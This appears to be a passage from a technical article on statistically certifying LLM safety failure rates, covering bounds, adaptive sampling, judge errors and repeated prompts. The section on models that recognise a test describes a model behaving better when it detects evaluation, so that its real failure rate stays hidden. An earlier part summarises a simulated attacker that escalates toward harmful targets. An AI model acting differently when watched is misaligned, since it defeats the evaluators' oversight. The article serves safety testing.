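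OpenAI's summary of Astra's safety is largely comparative too. For example, OpenAI says Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. A model can improve on its predecessor in every category and still exceed a fixed limit in some. In a September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

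Older documents contain some usable counts. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 describes a test with 200 conversations per moderation category, according to a copy on a Chinese blog, *OpenAI 放大招 12天第一项论文*. Zero failures in 200 random tests would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. But OpenAI selected the conversations that a classifier had scored as most harmful, so they are not a random sample of any category.

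For Anthropic, Kaur cites the 2023 Claude 2 model card, in which four of 328 held-out prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The one-sided upper bound is 2.8% of prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but counted prompts, so these numbers don't show what share of responses were harmful.

The table lists the bounds that these sample sizes support. All of them assume random, independent prompts. All except those for Claude 2 also assume no failures, so they are the best possible bounds.

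| Evaluation | Prompts | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, whole official test in one language | 12,000 | 0 assumed | 0.025% |
| AILuminate, one hazard (if equally divided) | 1,000 | 0 assumed | 0.30% |
| AdvBench, whole suite | 520 | 0 assumed | 0.57% |
| HarmBench, whole suite | 400 | 0 assumed | 0.75% |
| StrongREJECT, whole suite | 313 | 0 assumed | 0.95% |
| o1 test, one moderation category | 200 | 0 assumed | 1.5% |
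| Claude 2, held-out prompts | 328 | 4 | 2.8% |

If the tester fixed the number of tests in advance, anyone can calculate such a bound from two numbers per category, the number of failures and the number of tests. Kaur proposes that developers publish both numbers for every harm category and define what counts as one test. In a preliminary review of nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result for which the developer had given both numbers exactly.

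## What the certificate assumes about prompts, judges and the system

The error level δ limits only mistakes that come from chance in sampling. False certificates can be far more common than δ if the tester selects prompts badly, the judge misreads responses, the tests influence one another, or the model behaves differently in use.

### Choosing prompts within a category

The tester can use earlier results to pick the next category without affecting that category's failure rate, but using them to pick prompts within the category changes the rate the tester measures.

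In the earlier privacy category, nine of the ten equally common types of request fail 0.1% of the time and one fails 5% of the time, so the category's overall failure rate is 0.59%. If the tester notices the bad type, then draws half the prompts from the whole category and half from the bad type alone, the bad type makes up 55% of the tests. 2.8% of tests then fail, although the category's failure rate is under the 1% limit.

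The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the bad type failed 20% of the time, the category's failure rate would be 2.09%. A tester who stopped drawing that type after its first few failures, because the problem was already known, would then measure a rate of about 0.1% and might certify the category.

The remedy is to weight each result by

$$w=\frac{\Pi(x)}{q(x)},$$

where Π(x) is the chance of drawing prompt x under the stated distribution and q(x) is its actual chance. In the half-and-half example, a failure on the bad type counts as 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18 of a failure, and any other failure counts as 0.1/0.05 = 2. The weighted failure rate is 0.59% again. A betting account can use these weights if it multiplies the balance by 1 + λ(θ − wf) after each test, where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester must fix q before seeing each result and leave every prompt in the category some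 chance of selection.

Because the weights can make one failure count double, the tester can bet only about half as much without risking a negative balance, so certifying a category with no observed failures takes 598 tests instead of 299. If most failures occur in the favoured type, their small weights can make up for this. For the privacy category, which has a 0.59% failure rate, certification takes about 2,500 tests in the ideal case with the half-and-half design and about 3,000 with plain random sampling.

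*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured this trade-off in an experiment on model internals, not harm rates. Asiaee trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and built simplified versions of it. Each test swapped some internal values between two images and checked whether the simplified and original networks still gave the same answer. One adaptive sampler favoured internal units with a strong influence on the output, and another favoured units involved in earlier disagreements. Both drew 70% of their tests from the stated distribution, which keeps every weight below 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The table gives the median number of tests over five runs.

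| Task | Random sampling | Favouring influential units | Favouring past disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that agreement is below 70% (true rate about 55%) | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Certify agreement of at least 90% (true rate about 92%) | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Asiaee concludes that the history-based sampler helps to find failures but slows certification. The medians support only the claim about certification. Random sampling also had the faster median for showing low agreement, although the history-based sampler was faster in three of the five runs. Five runs are too few to measure the difference well. For certification, the middle half of the history-based sampler's results ranged from 806 to 4,031 tests.

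The experiment also shows how much a certificate depends on the stated distribution. One simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each test swapped about a tenth of the retained units, but only 68.9% when each test swapped half.

A stated distribution can include an attacker who adapts. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole conversation as one test and counts it as a failure if any reply reveals a harmful target, such as how to build a bomb. In one of its distributions, the simulated attacker moves closer to the target after the model answers and usually backs off after a refusal. Every conversation starts afresh and follows the same random rules, so the failure rate is well defined and the usual bounds apply. Across all the paper's distributions, the certified lower bound for the worst model reached 70%. A tester who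 changed the attacker's rules between conversations would again be measuring a shifting mixture.

### Labelling only some of the responses

Sometimes responses are cheap and reliable labels are expensive. *CELEUS* (2026) addresses this case with a fixed pool of N prompts and a cheap *surrogate score* for each response, such as another model's guess at whether it is wrong. The method then chooses which responses to label properly, favouring those where the guess is most likely to be mistaken. After each new label it computes

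$$\hat S=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{labelled}}f_j+\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}g_j\right)+\frac{f_i-g_i}{N\,q(i)},$$

where f is the true label, g is the surrogate score, i is the newly labelled response and q(i) was its chance of selection. The sums cover the responses as they stood before the new label. The bracket fills the gaps with guesses, and the last term corrects for their errors. On average, the selection probabilities cancel and Ŝ equals the pool's true failure rate, however poor the guesses are. The method feeds these values into an e-process, so the tester can stop at any time. Poor guesses require more labels but don't weaken the guarantee.

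The experiments measured error rates on three public benchmarks for sentiment, general knowledge and news topics. The target was a 95% interval 5 percentage points wide.

| Benchmark | Random labelling | Improved calculation, no surrogate | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method saved 54% to 62% of the labels. The version in the middle column, which uses neither surrogate scores nor selective sampling, achieved between 62% and 82% of that saving. The method saves only labels, because it needs the tested model's response to every prompt in the pool.

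An interval 5 points wide is far too wide for a limit of 1%. The pool's failure rate can also differ from the rate in the distribution that produced the pool. *CELEUS* allows for this with a Hoeffding correction that depends only on the pool size, N. If the correction is assigned half of a 5% error level, it is 0.44 percentage points for the 115,700 MMLU questions but 4.7 points for a category with 1,000 prompts. Each category would need about 21,900 prompts to bring the correction below 1 point, though an exact binomial correction would need fewer.

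*CELEUS* also shows that careless data reuse can push a method's error rate above its stated level. In simulations, an earlier method, Cer-Eval, used the same labels to group the prompts and to compute its intervals. At a stated error level of 5%, those intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when the method stopped, compared with 2.1% for the intervals from *CELEUS*.

### Audits that search for a failing subgroup

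Red-teamers often pick their tests freely, and nobody can write down the probabilities needed for weights. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what such an audit can still establish. At each step the auditor picks a subgroup of prompts, which must make up at least a set share of all prompts, and tests a random member of it. The method then tests two hypotheses together:

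- The *model's hypothesis* is that no subgroup above the minimum size fails more often than the limit allows.
- The *auditor's hypothesis* is that within m tests the auditor will have found a failing subgroup and will keep testing failing subgroups from then on.

The auditor bets against the model's hypothesis from the start. If the account tracking this bet reaches 1/δ, the audit finds that some subgroup is over the limit. A second account, opened at test m, tracks a bet that the auditor's chosen subgroups are within the limit. If it reaches 1/δ, the model passes. At most one of the hypotheses can be true, so each test can use the full δ. Zhou and colleagues prove that the wait until test m is unavoidable, because before then no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can pass a model with probability above δ, even if the model should pass.

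Passing the audit certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failing subgroup exists, the subgroups it selects are eventually failing ones. Even then, a pass certifies the system only in the limit as m grows. After a finite audit, a pass shows that this auditor did not settle on a failing subgroup, so a weak auditor may pass a bad model. In simulations with science questions and an artificially degraded model, auditors using strategies fixed in advance frequently passed the model, although an auditor who already knew the bad subgroup could expose it in 15 to 25 tests.

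Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% across 28 categories. The limit on disagreement was 17%. Their adaptive auditor was not given the categories, yet it concentrated on those with low agreement and exposed the failure more often than all but one of the strategies fixed in advance. The exception used prior knowledge of which categories were weak.

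A claim about *every* subgroup is much stronger than a claim about 12 named categories. If each prompt either always fails or never does, and a subgroup must contain at least 5% of prompts, one possible subgroup contains all the failing prompts and just enough others to reach 5%. With an overall failure rate of p, that subgroup fails at a rate of p/0.05, so keeping it below 1% requires an overall failure rate below 0.05%.

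### Errors by the judge

Suppose the judge catches a share s of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. (From here on, f is this false-alarm rate.) The judge then flags a response with probability

$$o(p)=s\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

With s = 0.8 and f = 2%, a model that never fails still has an observed rate of 2%. It would pass the zero-failure rule only 0.24% of the time, because passing requires 299 tests without a false alarm. Missed harms lower the observed rate instead. If the judge raises no false alarms but misses one harm in five, a category can fail almost 1.25% of the time and still have an observed rate below 1%.

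If s and f are known, and s is larger than f, the tester can correct for both errors by comparing the observed rate with o(θ) instead of θ. At θ = 1% the corrected limit is 2.78%. A category with a true failure rate of 0.1% has an observed rate of 2.08%. These two rates are harder to tell apart than 0.1% and 1%, since

d(0.0208, 0.0278) ≈ 0.0010.

The inverse distance rises from about 148 to about 1,000, so certification in the ideal case takes about 3,000 tests instead of 445. False alarms cause most of the increase. In 10,000 responses, the judge flags about 200 harmless ones and 8 harmful ones. The inverse distance would be 668 with false alarms alone and 186 with missed harms alone.

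In practice, the tester has to estimate s and f from human-labelled responses. A safe procedure assigns half of δ to this estimate and uses the lowest plausible values of s and f, because these give the strictest corrected limit. Suppose the judge raises false alarms on 20 of 1,000 responses that people labelled harmless. The lower bound on f is then 1.23%, which lowers the corrected limit to 2.01% even if s is known exactly. The category with an observed rate of 2.08% exceeds that limit and will probably never be certified, although its true rate is a tenth of what is allowed. With 200 false alarms in 10,000 harmless responses, certification is possible but takes about 8,800 tests.

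A better remedy is for people to review every response that the judge flags. If the reviewers make no mistakes, false alarms disappear and the rate of confirmed failures is s·p. The tester compares this rate with s·θ, which is 0.8% here. Certification then takes about 560 tests, and people review only about 12 of the responses.

| Judge | Ideal number of tests |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 445 |
| s = 0.8 and f = 2%, both known | 3,000 |
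| Same judge, f estimated from 10,000 harmless responses | 8,800 |
| Same judge, f estimated from 1,000 harmless responses | Probably never certified |
| People review every flag, s known | 560 |
| People review every flag, s estimated from 100 harmful responses | 810 |

The last row assumes that the judge caught 80 of the 100 harmful responses, which gives a lower bound of 71% on s.

Reviewing flagged responses doesn't reveal the harms that the judge missed. At a failure rate of 0.1%, only about one response in 5,000 is a missed harm, so a random check of unflagged responses would rarely find any. The tester has to estimate s instead from harmful responses written by people or produced by less safe models. If those are more blatant than the tested model's own failures, the estimate will be too high and the certificate too lenient. The judge's accuracy may also vary by category, so each category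 needs its own s and f. Developers would need to publish these error rates with the counts that Kaur wants from them.

A failure rate depends on how failure is defined, even if the judge makes no mistakes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested models on 90 prompts from the public safety benchmark AIR-BENCH, five in each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness in word choice. The judge sorted responses into types, so Broadwater could recalculate the failure rates under different definitions.

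| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Also failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Also incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

GPT-OSS has an observed rate below 2% under the first two definitions and almost four times that under the third. The tester should therefore set both the definition and the limit before testing starts.

### Repeated responses to one prompt

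Broadwater's design produces 9,000 responses per model, but they are not 9,000 independent tests of the benchmark's categories. Responses to one prompt tend to be alike, and repeating a prompt gives no information about the prompts that the tester didn't draw. A standard approximation for m prompts with r responses each is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mr}{1+(r-1)\rho},$$

where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does.

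| ρ | Effective tests, all 90 prompts | Effective tests, one category of 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 826 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 178 | 10 |
| 1 | 90 | 5 |

This formula can't support a certificate, because the tester doesn't know ρ and can't estimate it when no failures have occurred. A guarantee has to allow for ρ = 1, and in that case five prompts without a failure show only that less than about 45% of the category's prompts fail, however often the tester repeated each one.

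The betting account has the same weakness. Suppose 4% of a category's prompts always fail and the rest never do. A tester who draws one prompt and repeats it 332 times has a 96% chance of certifying the category.

The remedy is to count each prompt as one test. The tester can still take several responses per prompt and use the share that failed as the result, which the account can handle because it is between 0 and 1. A certificate at a 1% limit still needs at least 299 different prompts, so it is usually better to collect extra responses from new prompts.

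Broadwater acknowledges that uncertainty estimates that assume independence may be too optimistic when responses are correlated. To compare temperature settings, Broadwater computed the intervals by resampling whole prompts, so that repeated responses were not treated as separate prompts. Repetition also measures a different quantity, how often users who retry will encounter a failure. For every model, fewer prompts had a perfect record after repeated sampling than after three responses each.

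### Prompt sets of limited size

A benchmark has a fixed number of prompts, and the tester has to decide whether the certificate covers only those prompts or the wider distribution they came from. Covering only the fixed set takes fewer tests. Suppose a category has 1,000 prompts and each always gives the same result. If the failure rate is at least 1%, at least ten prompts fail, and testing 258 prompts at random, without repeats, would find at least one of them with 95% probability. With an unlimited supply of prompts, this would take 299 tests.

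To assess failure rates on the wider distribution, the tester can use the fixed prompts if the benchmark's makers drew them independently from that distribution. If each prompt is used once, in random order, it counts as a fresh draw, and the ordinary betting account needs no correction for the size of the pool. *CELEUS* includes a correction because it chooses prompts selectively. With 1,000 prompts, however, the tester can run at most 1,000 tests before needing new prompts. The category with a 0.8% failure rate needs about 13,800 tests, so it would almost certainly end as inconclusive.

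Prompts are fresh only if they had no influence on the model. *CELEUS* assumes that the model was fixed before anyone drew the pool of prompts. If a developer tests a model, trains it on the prompts that failed and tests it again on the same set, the second test may find no failures even though similar prompts still cause them. The tester needs new prompts for each version, or a private set whose results don't guide training.

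### Tests that arrive as a stream

Some tests come from real traffic, where one user's requests resemble each other and topics change from day to day. The chance of failure then varies during the run and may depend on earlier results. Xu and Lu (2026), in *StreamLTT*, extend Learn Then Test to such data. They replace the fixed failure rate with the *average predictable risk*,

$$\bar p_N=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n,$$

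where p_n is the chance that test n fails, given everything known just before its result. A certificate now covers the average chance of failure over the run that took place. It extends to next month's traffic only if that traffic is similar.

Xu and Lu offer two methods for testing this average, both for a number of tests fixed in advance. One uses Hoeffding's inequality and is valid at any sample size. The other estimates the variance and is valid only in the limit of a large sample. They compared the two on forecasts of electricity use, traffic and weather, with limits of 5% or 10%, and tested many decision rules at once with δ = 10%. The Hoeffding version wrongly certified at least one rule in 0.01% of runs, and the variance-based version in 9.0%. The Hoeffding version certified 75.3% of rules and the variance-based version 76.7%, so the stronger guarantee reduced the share certified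 only slightly there.

At a limit of 1% the Hoeffding version would be expensive, because it again needs 14,979 clean tests. Wald's account can do the same job with 332 clean tests, provided that the tester never changes the bet λ. After n tests, the account's expected growth factors multiply to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda(\theta-p_t)\bigr)\ \le\ \bigl(1+\lambda(\theta-\bar p_n)\bigr)^n,$$

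because a product of positive numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal. If the average chance of failure so far is at or above θ, the right-hand side is at most 1. The account's balance is then no higher than that of a fair account, in which the tester divides each result's multiplier by its expected value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the account ever reaches 20 while the average is at or above θ is at most 5%. The argument also works for an opening dollar split among several fixed bets, but not for bets that change with the results.

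This interpretation also explains the example from Bhardwaj and colleagues in which one coin flip decides whether every test succeeds or fails. After the first clean test, the chance of failure is zero for the rest of that run, so a certificate for the run's average is correct. But the certificate gives no assurance about the next time someone starts the system.

### Updates during testing

If a provider changes the model, its instructions or its safety filters during testing, the average failure rate over the run can hide the current version's rate. For example, if a model fails 0.1% of the time for 900 tests and 5% of the time for the next 100, the average is 0.59%. A certificate that the failure rate is below 1% would be correct for the run as a whole, even though the current version fails at five times that limit.

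The safest remedy is to settle on one model version before testing and, after any change, to open a new account and treat the old results as a pilot. If the provider might change the model without notice, the tester can also watch for a rise in the failure rate. Zhou and colleagues describe a suitable method, which they use because an auditor may need time to find a weak spot. They split the opening dollar among accounts that start betting on failure at different times. If the account that starts just after the update holds one thousandth of the dollar, a rise to 5% would take about 240 tests to detect. A tester who knew when the update happened and put the whole dollar on that account would need about 73.

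A model's failure rate can depend on its settings as well as its version. In Broadwater's experiments, GPT-OSS-20B failed about 8% of the time at temperature zero and about 3% at temperature 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little. A certificate should therefore state the settings, the system instructions and any filters that were active during testing.

### Models that recognise a test

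A model may behave better in a test than in use if it can tell the two apart. Suppose it recognises a fraction a of the test prompts as tests and never fails on them, but fails on the others at its usual rate p. The observed failure rate is then (1 − a)p. With a = 90%, a category that fails 5% of the time in use has an observed rate of 0.5% and can be certified as below 1%. More tests would estimate the 0.5% more precisely but would not correct the error.

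In principle, the tester could lower the limit to (1 − a)θ, as for a judge that misses harms. People can measure a judge's errors by rereading the responses, but rereading doesn't show whether the model recognised a test, because a harmless response looks the same either way. If the model recognises every test, the results contain no information about its failure rate in use.

Adaptive sampling can make it easier for the system to detect that it is being tested. If the system retains earlier conversations, several hundred weapons requests in a row are an obvious sign of a test. The chance of failure may then fall as testing goes on, and the betting account will correctly certify a low average failure rate that ordinary users would not experience. Running every test in a new session without memory prevents this, but it doesn't remove cues within the prompt itself.

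A tester can look for such cues by writing each request in two versions, one like a benchmark question and one like an ordinary message. If the failure rates differ, wording affects the result, and the tester should use the realistic version for the certificate. Equal rates are weaker evidence that cues have no effect, because the model may respond to a cue that both versions share. OpenAI cautioned against reading too much into GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests, and the same caution applies to certificates.

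Sampling from real conversations avoids artificial prompts, and the average predictable risk is a suitable target for it. But harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. If one message in 1,000 asks about weapons, the tester has to search about 299,000 messages to find the 299 needed for the zero-failure rule. These conversations also exist only after release, so they can't support the decision to release the model.
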